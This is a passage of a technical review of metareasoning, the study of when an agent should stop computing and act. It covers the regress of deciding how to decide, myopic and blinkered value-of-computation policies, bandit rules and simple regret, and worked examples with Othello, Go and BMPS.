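In the model of Lin and colleagues, the planner fixes the order of the computations, and the agent decides only whether the next one happens now, later or never. A planner with a million instructions therefore has about a million configurations, which occur in sequence. By contrast, an agent that can run 40 yes-or-no tests in any order has $3^{40}$ belief states, or about $10^{19}$, because each test is either not yet run, positive or negative. Conitzer and Sandholm's second problem, about which action to evaluate, becomes trivial if there is only one action, because the agent has no choice of what to evaluate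 next.

The two papers also measure difficulty against different things. Lin and colleagues compare the metalevel problem with the planner's running time, so if the planner needs a century, the metalevel problem could take several centuries under their theorem. Conitzer and Sandholm compare it with the length of the problem's description, and a description of 40 tests fits on a page. A program could find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of a list of all the belief states, but that list would have $10^{19}$ entries.

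Planners that make random choices fall between these cases. Lin and colleagues point out that a deterministic machine can imitate a randomized one by trying every possible sequence of random choices, but that this may take exponentially longer. For example, thirty coin flips have about a billion possible sequences.

The common claim holds for some metalevel problems but not others. Deciding whether to continue one fixed procedure is about as hard as running it to the end, while deciding which of many computations to run next can be much harder than running them all. Both decisions take too much computation for an agent to make them exactly before every step.

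### Who decides how long to decide?

The economics paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. According to expected utility theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π should calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

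Deciding whether more thinking is worth the resources it uses takes thinking, which uses resources too. An agent that wants to be optimal should account for those as well, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) argues that this regress makes metareasoning an inadequate model of limited agents.

The total time can be finite even if there are infinitely many levels. Suppose that a decision takes ten seconds of thought, choosing how long to think takes one second, and each further level takes a tenth as long as the one below. The total is about 11.1 seconds. If each level takes longer than the one below, as with Lin and colleagues' exact method, the total has no limit. But even when the total is finite, an agent that had to settle every higher level first could never begin. Any working system needs a level at which it follows a rule without first calculating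 whether the rule is worth following.

One solution is to make that top rule so fast that its running time doesn't matter. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the regress "Hamlet's problem", accepts a less than optimal choice at the highest level and questions whether "optimal" means anything when an analysis could always go further. This solution assumes that the rule takes little time compared with the computations it controls, and that its mistakes do less harm than the extra computation needed to avoid them. The first assumption is easy to check by timing the rule. *Learning to select computations*, for instance, includes the running time of its controller when it tests whether the method is worth using in the tornado example. The second is harder, because measuring the mistakes means comparing the rule with the optimal policy, which researchers can calculate only for small problems.

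Another solution is for a designer or a training process to search for a good rule before the agent starts work, so that the agent only has to follow it. This is the idea behind bounded optimality, which judges an agent's whole program by how well it performs on a given machine in a given range of environments. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian note that this is the same as optimising each decision only if the agent faces a single decision in a single situation. They compare the shift from decisions to programs to the move in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general policies for acting.

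Fixing the rule in advance assumes that someone has the time and computing power to search for it, and that the agent will face situations like those the rule was chosen for. A rule that is best on average can still be badly wrong in a particular case. The designer also has to decide how long to search for a better rule, so the regress remains, but outside the agent. But the designer does the search only once, and the agent may use the result millions of times, which is the advantage trained controllers rely on.

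### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman proves that the regress can end. In his example, someone chooses between $100 and an unknown prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person can see the number but does not know whether it is prime. A model that offers only the two prizes leaves out options such as testing the number on a computer. A model that includes these options must also include the person's uncertainty about them, since the test might take too long or the computer might not be able to do it. That uncertainty brings in further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, which are uncertain too.

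Lipman asks whether the list of options ever stops growing. Write $U(O)$ for everything the person is unsure about in a list of options $O$, and $D(U)$ for every way of acting or of reducing the uncertainty $U$ before acting. A complete list is one that satisfies

$$O = D(U(O)).$$

Repeating the two steps for every finite number of levels is generally not enough. For example, a procedure could run a calculation from the first level, then one that first appears at the second level, then one that first appears at the third, and so on. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but becomes possible once all of them are available. Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, using transfinite sequences, and proves that the list eventually stops growing. He has to limit how many separate parts of the person's uncertainty one calculation can draw on, although the limit can be infinite. Without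 this limit, no list is complete, because there are always more possible calculations than the model has states to describe them.

Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the person picks the option that looks best. He argues that this assumption is harmless, because nobody would choose an option that looked worse to them. Economists can therefore assume, without contradiction, that people with limited time to think choose the best way of deciding.

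The proof shows that a complete list exists but not how to construct one, so it gives a program nothing to run. It also takes the person's first impressions as given, however mistaken they are, and assumes that adding options doesn't change how the existing ones look. The economist, not the person, works through the levels. In Lipman's model, the person begins with an immediate sense of which option looks best, which takes no effort. That impression plays the same role as the quick rule at the top.

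### Planning as if each thought were the last

Lin and colleagues chose a rule that takes little compute. Before every step, their program estimates the value of thinking by assuming that the agent will think once more and then never again. Because the program makes a new estimate each time, the agent can still end up thinking for a long time.

The planner is Bounded RTDP, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2005. It simulates trips to the goal and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the expected cost of each action. With suitable starting values, the upper bounds never rise as the planner runs. The planner recommends the action with the lowest upper bound, which guarantees that the plan's expected cost is no higher than that bound.

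To estimate the value of another round of computation, the program must predict how far each upper bound will fall. It treats every amount between zero and the size of that bound's last fall as equally likely. The better of its two versions assumes that every bound falls by the same fraction $\rho$ of its own last fall.

Suppose action A's upper bound is 50 after falling by 2 in the last round, and action B's is 52 after falling by 8. After another round, the bounds will be $50 - 2\rho$ and $52 - 8\rho$, with $\rho$ uniform between 0 and 1. B's bound will be lower than A's if $\rho$ exceeds 1/3, which has a probability of 2/3. If the planner had to stay with A, its expected bound after the round would be 49. If it can switch to B, the expected bound is about 47.67. Another round therefore has an estimated saving of about 1.33 and is worth running if it costs less than that. If B's bound had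 last fallen by 3 instead of 8, B could not overtake A in one round, and the estimated saving would be zero.

The rule also relies on the planner's recent history, so if a round of computation changes no bounds, the program predicts that the next round won't either. This is a poor prediction for algorithms that start slowly, such as those that Conitzer and Sandholm describe.

The other version of the program treats the falls as independent. Lin and colleagues warn that this exaggerates the uncertainty about the bounds, and therefore the value of thinking. Both versions analyze only the two most promising actions in detail, so their running time grows linearly with the number of actions.

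### Where it worked and where it did not

Lin and colleagues tested the program on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with winds. In the simplest setting, the agent moves 11 cells at a time and the wind pushes it 10. The start and the goal are in the same column. The wind there usually blows against the agent, so a move straight towards the goal usually gains only one cell. In the neighbouring column, the same move with the wind behind it gains 21.

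A second setting adds a starting cell where thinking and moving each carry a penalty of 100, about ten times the penalty elsewhere. In the last two settings, wind moves the agent while it thinks. In one, the wind pushes the agent away from the goal almost everywhere. The other adds a helpful wind along the top row that can bring the agent back after it has been blown off course.

To measure how much an agent could gain from metareasoning, Lin and colleagues defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of the agent's crude starting plan divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Nobody can calculate the second cost in practice, so they replaced it with the cost of the best plan for the base problem, as if the agent had found that plan without thinking. Thinking can only add to that cost, so the result is an upper bound on the gap.

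| Setting | Cost of starting plan | Cost of best plan | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winds, with different prices for thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Winds, with different prices for moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Drifting while thinking | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Drifting, with a way back | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

They ran each method 1,000 times per setting and compared the program with simpler rules, such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds at the start or thinking with a fixed probability at each step. In the first setting, the version with linked falls beat the best-tuned simple rule at every level of penalty for thinking and moving. It also beat a rule that thought only when it had no record of how the bounds were changing, which suggests that the value estimates themselves helped. When the starting cell had a high penalty, the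 linked version thought for one round, moved to a cell with a lower penalty and continued thinking there. The version with independent falls did worse in both settings.

The program gained little when the agent drifted while it thought and had no way back. The best policy in that case is to think very little, and simply thinking for one to three rounds at the start was nearly optimal. The program did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried the agent to a cell where the program had no record of how the bounds were changing. The program then had to think for another round to get one, during which the agent drifted again.

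With a way back, the program did much better even though the gap was smaller. The gap describes only the starting cell, and Lin and colleagues note that the extra wind lowered the potential gain there but raised it in many other cells.

These results come from small artificial worlds, and the winds in the first one make the starting plan very bad by design. Lin and colleagues report the program's costs only in charts, so the table shows how much improvement was possible, not how much the program achieved. Their costs cover moves and rounds of thinking but not the time spent computing the estimates. They therefore assume, without testing it, that the rule takes little enough time to ignore.

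Lin and colleagues acknowledge that planning as if each thought were the last can undervalue thinking, because an agent may need many rounds of it before its plan improves. They tried estimating the value of several rounds at once, but each prediction depended on the one before, so errors accumulated and the program performed poorly.

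## What does the one-step estimate assume, and when does it fail?

Lin and colleagues' program planned as if each round of computation were the last. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had used the same shortcut to choose which positions an Othello program should examine next. The shortcut combines two simplifications, and most programs use both, but only one of them causes the shortcut to fail.

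### One computation at a time, each as if it were the last

Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), distinguish complete computations, after which the agent acts immediately, from partial ones, after which it continues computing. Their example is a chief executive who can run a simulation before deciding whether to close some factories. If the simulation settles the question, its value is the improvement in her decision minus the loss from the delay. Otherwise, its value depends on everything she might compute next, which makes exact values hard to calculate.

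Russell and Wefald avoid this with two assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single computations rather than sequences. An agent with 25 possible simulations then compares 25 options, instead of 625 ordered pairs or 15,625 triples. The single-step assumption is that the agent can value each computation as if it will act right afterwards, even though it will often keep computing.

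The meta-greedy assumption need not make the agent's choice of computations worse. The optimal policy also picks one computation at a time, and it picks correctly because the VOC includes the benefit of everything the agent will do later. The single-step assumption leaves out that later benefit.

### The formula and why it takes little computing

Let $s'$ be the belief state after the agent has run computation $E$ and seen the result. The one-step value of $E$ is

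$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c.$$

The one-step value of a computation is the expected value of the best-looking action after the computation, minus the value of the best-looking action now, minus the cost of the computation. The one-step policy, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy, runs the computation with the highest one-step value if that value is positive, and otherwise stops and acts. It recalculates the values after each result.

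The one-step estimate values each computation by averaging over its possible results. With 25 uncertain actions and simulations that either succeed or fail, this requires evaluating 50 cases per decision, whereas an exact solution involves about $10^{61}$ belief states.

The formula is simpler when the computation concerns an action that is currently behind. Suppose the leading action is worth 10, and a computation might show that another action is worth 6, 8, 11 or 13, each with probability 1/4. Only 11 and 13 would make the agent switch, for gains of 1 and 3, so the computation is worth $(1 + 3)/4 = 1$ before subtracting its cost. How far 6 and 8 fall below 10 makes no difference.

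As with the queen blunder in chess, a computation is worth nothing if no result could make the agent switch actions. The agent's current estimate of the leading action's value is already the average of the estimates it might hold after the computation. If that action remains the best whatever the result, the computation leaves the agent's expected payoff unchanged before $c$ is subtracted.

### The Othello program

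Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS\*, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current Othello position. Each computation expands one position at the edge of the tree by generating every position one move further on and scoring each with an evaluation function. MGSS\* keeps running the expansion with the highest one-step value until no expansion has a positive value, then plays the move that looks best. It uses statistics gathered from Othello to predict how far an expansion might shift a position's score. Russell and Wefald matched it against standard alpha-beta search, which searches to a set depth and skips branches that cannot affect its choice of move. Both programs used the same evaluation function, and MGSS\* won clearly while expanding far fewer positions.

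*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first appeared in 1990) gives figures for MGSS2, an improved version that generates one new position at a time instead of all the successors at once.

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

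Against the deeper alpha-beta search, MGSS2 examined about one position for every 61 its opponent examined. Russell had adjusted how heavily the program weighed time until it played at least as well as its opponent, so the main result is the reduction in positions examined, and the wins are closer to a condition of the test. The wins would also be weak evidence, since a player facing an equal opponent would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. The count of positions leaves out the time MGSS2 spent choosing them. Russell admits that his formula is "not that easy to evaluate on the fly", and the program relies on approximations and on tables prepared in advance. He calls the results preliminary.

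For some positions, a quick test can show that expanding them is worth nothing, so the program doesn't need the formula. Suppose move A is worth 10, and the opponent has three replies to move B, leading to positions worth 6, 8 and 9 to the program. The opponent would choose the reply worth 6, so B is worth 6. Expanding the reply worth 8 or the one worth 9 cannot raise B's value, because the opponent could still choose the reply worth 6. Expanding the reply worth 6 can raise B to 8 at most, because the opponent could choose the reply worth 8 instead. No single expansion can raise B above 10, so the program ignores all three.

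But the estimates for all three replies might be too low. If a closer look raised each to 12, B would be the better move, and the program would miss this unless its estimate of A fell below 8. A search to a fixed depth avoids this mistake because it follows B's replies until it finds one that actually leaves B worse than A.

In the paper that reports the Othello win, Russell and Wefald show that their method's single-step assumption is "untenable in general".

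### When one result cannot change the agent's mind

The smallest example of the failure is the earlier problem with one uncertain action, B, and a known action, A, worth 0.7. Even a successful first simulation raises the estimate for B only from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so that simulation has a one-step value of $-c$ and the one-step policy stops immediately.

Two successes in a row would raise the estimate for B to 3/4, which gains the agent 0.05. The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2 and the second then succeeds with probability 2/3, so both succeed with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent simulates B once, quits if the simulation fails, and otherwise simulates once more. This plan gains $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.05 = \tfrac{1}{60}$ on average, before subtracting $c$ for each simulation. The agent always runs the first simulation and runs the second with probability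 1/2, so it subtracts $1.5c$ on average. The plan is worth following whenever $c$ is below 1/90, or about 0.011.

Adding a third simulation after two successes improves the plan further. The third result would raise the estimate to 4/5 or lower it to 3/5, and if it fell to 3/5 the agent would go back to A. This plan gains 0.025 on average and uses $\tfrac{11}{6}$ simulations on average, so it is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 3/220, or about 0.0136. When $c$ is above that, no plan is worthwhile, and the one-step policy is right to stop.

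Below it, the policy's loss grows as $c$ falls. At $c = 0.01$ the best plan gains only about 0.007. As $c$ approaches zero, the best possible gain approaches the value of perfect information, which is 0.045 here because B is better than A 30% of the time, and by 0.15 on average when it is. The one-step policy gains nothing at any $c$, because its estimate of what the simulation can add is zero. According to *Learning to select computations*, the value of information always lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information. Here the one-step value is zero, so the gap between these bounds is the full 0.045.

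The estimate also depends on how a designer divides the work into steps. If two simulations counted as a single computation, that computation would be worth 1/60 before its cost, and the one-step policy would run it whenever $2c$ was below 1/60, or $c$ below 1/120. That recovers only part of the loss, because the agent can no longer stop after a first failure. MGSS2 uses a version of this idea. Its formula covers groups of new positions, and the program uses the highest expected benefit per position.

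The problem gets worse as evidence accumulates. Before any simulations, a success moves the estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.667. After ten successes and ten failures, another success moves it only from 0.5 to 0.522, so if A leads by 0.03, the one-step estimate gives the next simulation no value. When Hay and colleagues tested the one-step policy on 25 uncertain actions, it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

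### Returns that rise before they fall

The 0.7 example, like the robot at the gap, violates the natural assumption that each extra piece of information is worth less than the one before. The table shows what an agent gains, before costs, if it runs a fixed number of simulations of B and then chooses.

| Simulations | Total gain | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
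| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0267 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.0286 | 0.0019 |
| 6 | 0.0321 | 0.0036 |

The second simulation adds more than the first, and the sixth adds more than the fifth. The later unevenness occurs because the number of successes is always a whole number, so only some simulations bring a new combination of results just over the 0.7 line.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, studied this effect in problems where someone has a limited number of measurements to find the best of several alternatives. They show that the value of information is not always concave, so an extra measurement can be worth more than the previous one. As a result, someone facing many identical alternatives often does better by ignoring some of them than by measuring them all equally. In the classes of problem they analyse, the value of information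 becomes concave once each alternative has had enough measurements.

The same thing happens if the agent has four actions like B, besides the known action worth 0.7, and must decide in advance how to divide four simulations among those four. Simulating each action once gains nothing, because no estimate can rise above 2/3, which is less than 0.7. Simulating one action four times gains 0.0267. Simulating two actions twice each gains 0.0278, because at least one of them succeeds twice with probability 5/9. The best division therefore leaves two of the four actions unsimulated, although the agent has no reason to think they are worse.

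Economists had found this problem earlier. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces it to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, which assumed a finite number of possible states of the world and of possible signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions under which returns also rise over some range in a more general setting. Whitmeyer shows that the value of information is always concave under one natural measure of its amount and almost never concave under another. An agent deciding how many simulations to run can't choose the measure, because each simulation uses a fixed amount of resources.

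Searching for a route has the same difficulty. Prasangsit (1999), in a summary of another chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, describes DTA\*, a search program that Russell and Wefald tried on the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four board. The program estimates how many moves remain after each option, and these estimates can only rise as it searches further. Searching the other options further can therefore only make them look worse, so the program can switch options only if more search raises its estimate for the one that currently looks best.

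Suppose the favourite appears to lead to a solution in 20 moves and the runner-up in 22. The program has found three ways to continue from the favourite, estimated at 20, 20 and 21 moves. The favourite's estimate is the lowest of these, so the program will not switch until all three rise above 22. Any one expansion therefore has a one-step value below zero.

DTA\* first expands the continuation whose estimate is least likely to rise far enough, because one failure makes the remaining expansions pointless. If the estimates of two continuations have chances of 0.2 and 0.9 of rising above 22, starting with the first takes 1.2 expansions on average, while starting with the second takes 1.9. Quitting after the first failed simulation of B saves work for the same reason.

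### Which way the error goes

The one-step policy can stop computing too early, but it never continues when it should stop. Hay and colleagues prove that if it computes in some belief state, the optimal policy computes there too. The one-step value is the value of a plan the agent could follow, which is to run one computation and then act, so if that plan beats stopping, the best plan must beat stopping too.

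The theorem does not guarantee that the two policies run the same computation. In Scully and Terenin's example with two unopened boxes, the one-step policy starts with box 1 and the optimal policy starts with box 2.

Hay and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the one-step policy would stop in the current belief state and in every state that further computing could lead to, the optimal policy stops too. This is because the net gain from any plan is the sum of the one-step values of its computations, each multiplied by the probability that the agent runs that computation. If none of those values is positive, no plan has a positive net gain.

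For the two-step plan in the 0.7 example, the sum is

$$-c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{30} - c\right) = \tfrac{1}{60} - 1.5c.$$

The second simulation, which the agent runs only after a success, has a one-step value of $\tfrac{1}{30} - c$. The one-step policy never runs it, because the first simulation has a negative one-step value.

Whether the converse holds therefore depends on $c$, the penalty for each simulation. If $c$ is at least 1/30, the one-step value is not positive in any state the agent could reach, so the theorem guarantees that stopping is right. If $c$ is between 3/220 and 1/30, stopping is still right, but the theorem doesn't apply, because the one-step policy would continue after a first success. If $c$ is below 3/220, stopping is a mistake.

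The converse also gives the limit on the number of simulations in the earlier examples. After $n$ simulations, the one-step gain is at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, which falls as $n$ grows. Once this bound is no greater than $c$, the one-step policy stops in every later state, so the optimal policy does too. With the known action worth 0.7 and $c = 0.01$, the limit is 18 simulations, though the optimal policy runs at most three.

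### When the one-step estimate is exactly right about stopping

Suppose a company pays 2 for every hour it spends improving a delivery route. If the first hour saves 5, the second 3 and the third 1, the one-step policy stops after two hours, which is the best time to stop. If the savings come in the order 1, 3 and 5, the policy never starts because the first hour saves less than it costs, even though all three hours together would save 9 for a cost of 6.

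The one-step policy stops at the right time whenever each further step gains no more than the one before. When results are uncertain, this must hold for every possible sequence of results, not just on average. More exactly, once no computation is worth doing by the one-step estimate, that must remain true whatever the later results are.

Pandora's box meets this condition. A box's index is the value of the best prize so far at which opening the box would break even, so opening it has positive one-step value only while the best prize so far is below the index. The best prize so far never falls, so a box that is not worth opening now will never be worth opening later. The one-step policy and Weitzman's rule therefore stop under the same condition. They differ only in the order in which they open the boxes, and in Scully and Terenin's example the one-step policy's order does 0.1 worse.

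The earlier example in which the known action was worth 0.5 breaks the condition only slightly. At $c = 0.01$, the one-step policy simulates B once, stops, and gains 0.073 of the possible 0.077. With the known action at 0.7, the same policy gains nothing, because a single result is no longer enough to change which action looks best at the start.

### Look-ahead is not the same as length

The one-step policy looks only one computation ahead, but it makes a new estimate after every result, so it can keep computing for a long time. Suppose an agent faces 100 closed boxes. Each costs 1 to open and has a 1% chance of containing a prize worth 200, and the agent can keep only one prize. Until it finds a prize, opening another box has an expected gain of 2 and a one-step value of 1, so the policy keeps opening boxes. It opens 63 on average and sometimes all 100. The policy is optimal in this example.

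Now suppose there is a single prize of 200 behind two doors, one after the other, and each door costs 1 to open. Opening the first door only reveals the second. This doesn't improve any choice the agent could make immediately afterwards, so its one-step value is $-1$. The agent therefore leaves the first door closed and misses a certain prize, even though under the same policy it would open 100 boxes in search of an unlikely one. Recalculating doesn't help, because the agent never reaches the belief state in which opening the second door is worth 199.

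## How far can a controller look ahead without solving the whole problem?

The agent with two doors went wrong because its estimate covered only one computation. Covering every possible sequence of computations would usually take far too long. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates between these extremes, usually by replacing the agent's real future with a simpler imagined one in which a computation's value is easy to work out.

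### Thinking about one action at a time

Under the blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues, the agent values a simulation of an action by assuming that it will keep simulating that action for as long as that is worthwhile and never simulate any other. It runs the simulation with the highest value and then recalculates all the values, so in practice it can switch between actions. It stops when no value is positive.

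This works only if the actions are independent, meaning that each computation gives information about only one action. While the agent simulates B, its beliefs about the other actions then stay the same, and only the expected value of the best one matters. A problem with 25 uncertain actions therefore splits into 25 small problems, each with one uncertain action and one known alternative, like the earlier examples with A and B.

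A program can solve these small problems in advance. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the reward, each problem has at most 276 belief states. Hay and colleagues solved the problem for 129 evenly spaced values of the known alternative and interpolated between them. The resulting table has about 35,600 entries and works for any number of actions that start from the same beliefs.

The blinkered value of a computation always lies between its one-step value and its optimal value, because the blinkered agent's plans include running one computation and then acting, and all of its plans are also available to the optimal agent. The blinkered policy is optimal when only one action is uncertain. In the example where A is worth 0.7 and each simulation of B lowers the payoff by 0.01, it gains the 0.007 that the one-step policy misses. It also opens both doors in the two-door example, because both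 concern the same prize.

The controller can still stop too early when the agent needs to learn about two actions. Suppose action A is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and action B is worth −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. One computation reveals A's value and another reveals B's, and each reduces the agent's net payoff by 0.05. The agent favours A, which is worth 1 on average.

- Checking only B is useless, because even 0.8 is less than 1.
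- Checking only A is useless too, because even if A turns out to be worth 0, it is merely level with B's average.
- Checking A, and then B if A is worth 0, gains 0.8 a quarter of the time. That is 0.2 on average for 1.5 computations, or 0.125 after costs.

The blinkered policy gives both computations a value of −0.05 and stops. In Scully and Terenin's example with two unopened boxes, it makes the same mistake as the one-step policy and opens box 1 first, because it values each box as if the other would stay closed.

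Hay and colleagues compared the policies on problems with 25 uncertain actions, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties per simulation. They measured how much worse the chosen action was than the best one, plus the total penalty for the simulations. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other method. The one-step policy soon got stuck, so its results levelled off as the penalty shrank. The test favoured the blinkered policy because the actions were independent and their success rates followed the distribution built into that policy.

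### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

Hay and colleagues also tested UCB1, the bandit rule inside the UCT algorithm, after adding a good stopping rule to it. It still chose the wrong simulations. UCB1 gives each action a score and picks the highest:

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the action's average result so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of trials. The second term favours actions that the agent has tried less often.

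The rule suits a gambler who keeps every win and pays for every loss. *Asymmetric Move Selection Strategies in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2016) defines this gambler's cumulative regret over $T$ plays as

$$CR_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^* - r_{I_t}),$$

where $r^*$ is the average reward of the best machine and $r_{I_t}$ is the reward from the machine played at time $t$. Under UCB1 this total grows only with the logarithm of $T$, which is about as slowly as any rule can manage. Going from 10,000 plays to a million raises the logarithm by only half. To keep its regret this low, UCB1 has to spend nearly all its plays on the machine that looks best.

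An agent running simulations cares about simple regret rather than cumulative regret. *VOI-aware MCTS* (2012) describes simple regret as the expected gap between the best action and the one the agent finally picks. Losses during simulation don't count towards it. *Doing Better Than UCT* (2011) points out that no rule can minimise both simple and cumulative regret at once, and that lower cumulative regret often comes with higher simple regret.

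Suppose the leading action has succeeded in 60% of 150 simulations and its rival in 50% of 100. UCB1 scores the leader at 0.87 and the rival at 0.83, so it simulates the leader again. But the agent will probably choose the leader anyway, and it most needs to know whether the rival is really better. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) similarly argues for exploring more widely inside a simulator, where an algorithm can confirm that bad actions are bad without real consequences. Minimizing cumulative regret is still the right goal when the trials themselves have real consequences, as when a doctor tries treatments on patients.

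Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, used a rule aimed at simple regret for the first move and UCT for the moves after it. This combination beat UCT in their tests. Below the first move, the search is only estimating how good a position is, so it makes sense to concentrate on the strongest continuations.

An agent could also run whichever computation gives it the most information. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that this agrees with the one-step value if the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The two don't agree in general when the agent has to choose an action. For example, a deep analysis of a queen blunder can give a chess program a lot of information without changing its move.

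### A bound that needs no prior, and a test in Go

The blinkered policy needs a prior, meaning a probability distribution over how good each action is before any simulations. Go programs usually have none. Hay and colleagues therefore worked out an upper limit on the value of more simulations that holds for any results between 0 and 1. If the agent spent its next $N$ simulations on a trailing action $i$, the gain would be at most

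$$\frac{2N(1-\bar{x}_\alpha)}{n_i}\exp\!\left(-1.37\,(\bar{x}_\alpha-\bar{x}_i)^2\, n_i\right),$$

where $\bar{x}_\alpha$ is the leader's average. The fraction limits how far the trailing action's average could end up above the leader's. The exponential limits the probability that it overtakes the leader at all, and shrinks quickly if the gap is wide or the agent has already simulated the action many times. A similar formula covers further simulations of the leader, which matter only if they pull its average below the runner-up's.

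In the example above, the limit per simulation is about 0.0020 for the rival and 0.0009 for the leader. An agent that follows these limits simulates the rival, whereas UCB1 simulates the leader. Hay and colleagues tested the rule on 25 actions with between 200 and 2,000 simulations, over 10,000 trials. UCB1 did considerably worse at every budget.

The rule looks ahead in the same way as the blinkered policy, because $N$ can be all the simulations the agent has left. But it uses a bound on the value instead of the value itself. The bound may be loose, and it helps the agent choose well only if it is loose by similar amounts for different actions.

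For the Go test, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong open-source program, and played the new version against Pachi's own UCT engine on a 9×9 board. The new version worked as follows:

1. It chose the first move of each simulation by the limits above, and left the later moves to UCT.
2. It stopped simulating when the highest limit per simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and then played a move.
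3. It saved unused simulations for later moves. The UCT engine could also save simulations but kept its original stopping rule.

The threshold represents the value of one more simulation later in the game, which nobody knows how to calculate. Hay and colleagues chose it by playing 1,000 games at each of several settings. With the best threshold, 0.000001, the new version won more games than UCT in nearly every comparison, and it won up to 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. Equal players would almost never produce a 64% win rate over 1,000 games by chance, although choosing the best setting after seeing the results may slightly inflate the figure.

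The new version changed both how it chose simulations and how it decided to stop, so it is harder to say which change was responsible. Hay and colleagues report that stopping early and saving simulations for later moves helped substantially, and most at intermediate budgets. With a small budget, stopping early leads to bad moves, and with a large one, the extra simulations add little to later moves. The UCT engine was also not Pachi's strongest engine.

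The theory assumes that every simulation of a move samples from the same distribution. This is false in Go, because UCT plays the later moves better as it learns, so the results drift. The theory also assumes that the agent discards its simulations after each move, whereas Pachi reuses those that still apply. When Hay and colleagues switched off reuse in both programs, the new version won even more often, though they call the comparison somewhat unfair to Pachi.

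### Mixing short-sighted and far-sighted estimates

Neither the blinkered policy nor the Go rule can value a computation that bears on several actions at once. *Learning to select computations* takes a different approach, called Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS). Since the expected gain from computing lies somewhere between the one-step value of information and the value of perfect information, BMPS calculates these limits and learns how far between them to place its estimate:

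$$\widehat{\text{VOC}} = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,c.$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the one-step value before subtracting cost, and $\text{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information. $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that the computation concerns, such as one city in the tornado example. Including it helps because a good agent investigates only a small part of a large problem, so $\text{VPI}$ is far too high an estimate of a computation's value. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1. The weight $w_4$ is at least 1 and allows for the cost of later computations.

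A training program tries one set of weights on thousands of simulated problems, records the average score, and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which set to try next. Only three weights can vary, so this takes few attempts.

The example in which A is worth 0.7 and each simulation of B costs 0.01 shows why it can work. If all the weight is on the value of perfect information (VPI) and $w_4$ is 4, the estimate is $\text{VPI} - 0.04$.

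| Results for B so far | Value of perfect information | Estimate | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 0.005 | Simulate |
| 1 failure | 0.009 | −0.031 | Stop |
| 1 success | 0.081 | 0.041 | Simulate |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.023 | −0.017 | Stop |
| 2 successes | 0.060 | 0.020 | Simulate |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.039 | −0.001 | Stop |
| 3 successes | 0.034 | −0.006 | Stop |

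The estimate is positive in exactly the states where the optimal agent continues computing, even though it does not equal the true value of computation. A controller needs only the right sign to decide whether to continue, and the right ranking to decide which computation to run.

These weights would not suit every cost. At a cost of 0.012, the same formula gives −0.003 at the start, so the agent would stop at once, although the best plan is still worth 0.003. *Learning to select computations* finds that the best-fitting weights change with the cost. On a prediction task, when a computation cost 0.001, perfect information had a weight of 0.76 and the one-step value had 0.46. When it cost 0.1, the one-step value had all the weight. When the cost is high, the agent does few computations, so a short look-ahead is enough.

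### How close the learned mixture came to optimal

*Learning to select computations* tests BMPS on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, an agent collects noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a stock will rise, and decides when to answer. It gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and can gather at most 29 pieces of evidence. Whatever the penalty for gathering evidence, BMPS scored at most 5.19% below the optimal policy. BMPS beat the one-step policy by 6.78% to 35.8% wherever the optimal policy used more than one piece of evidence.

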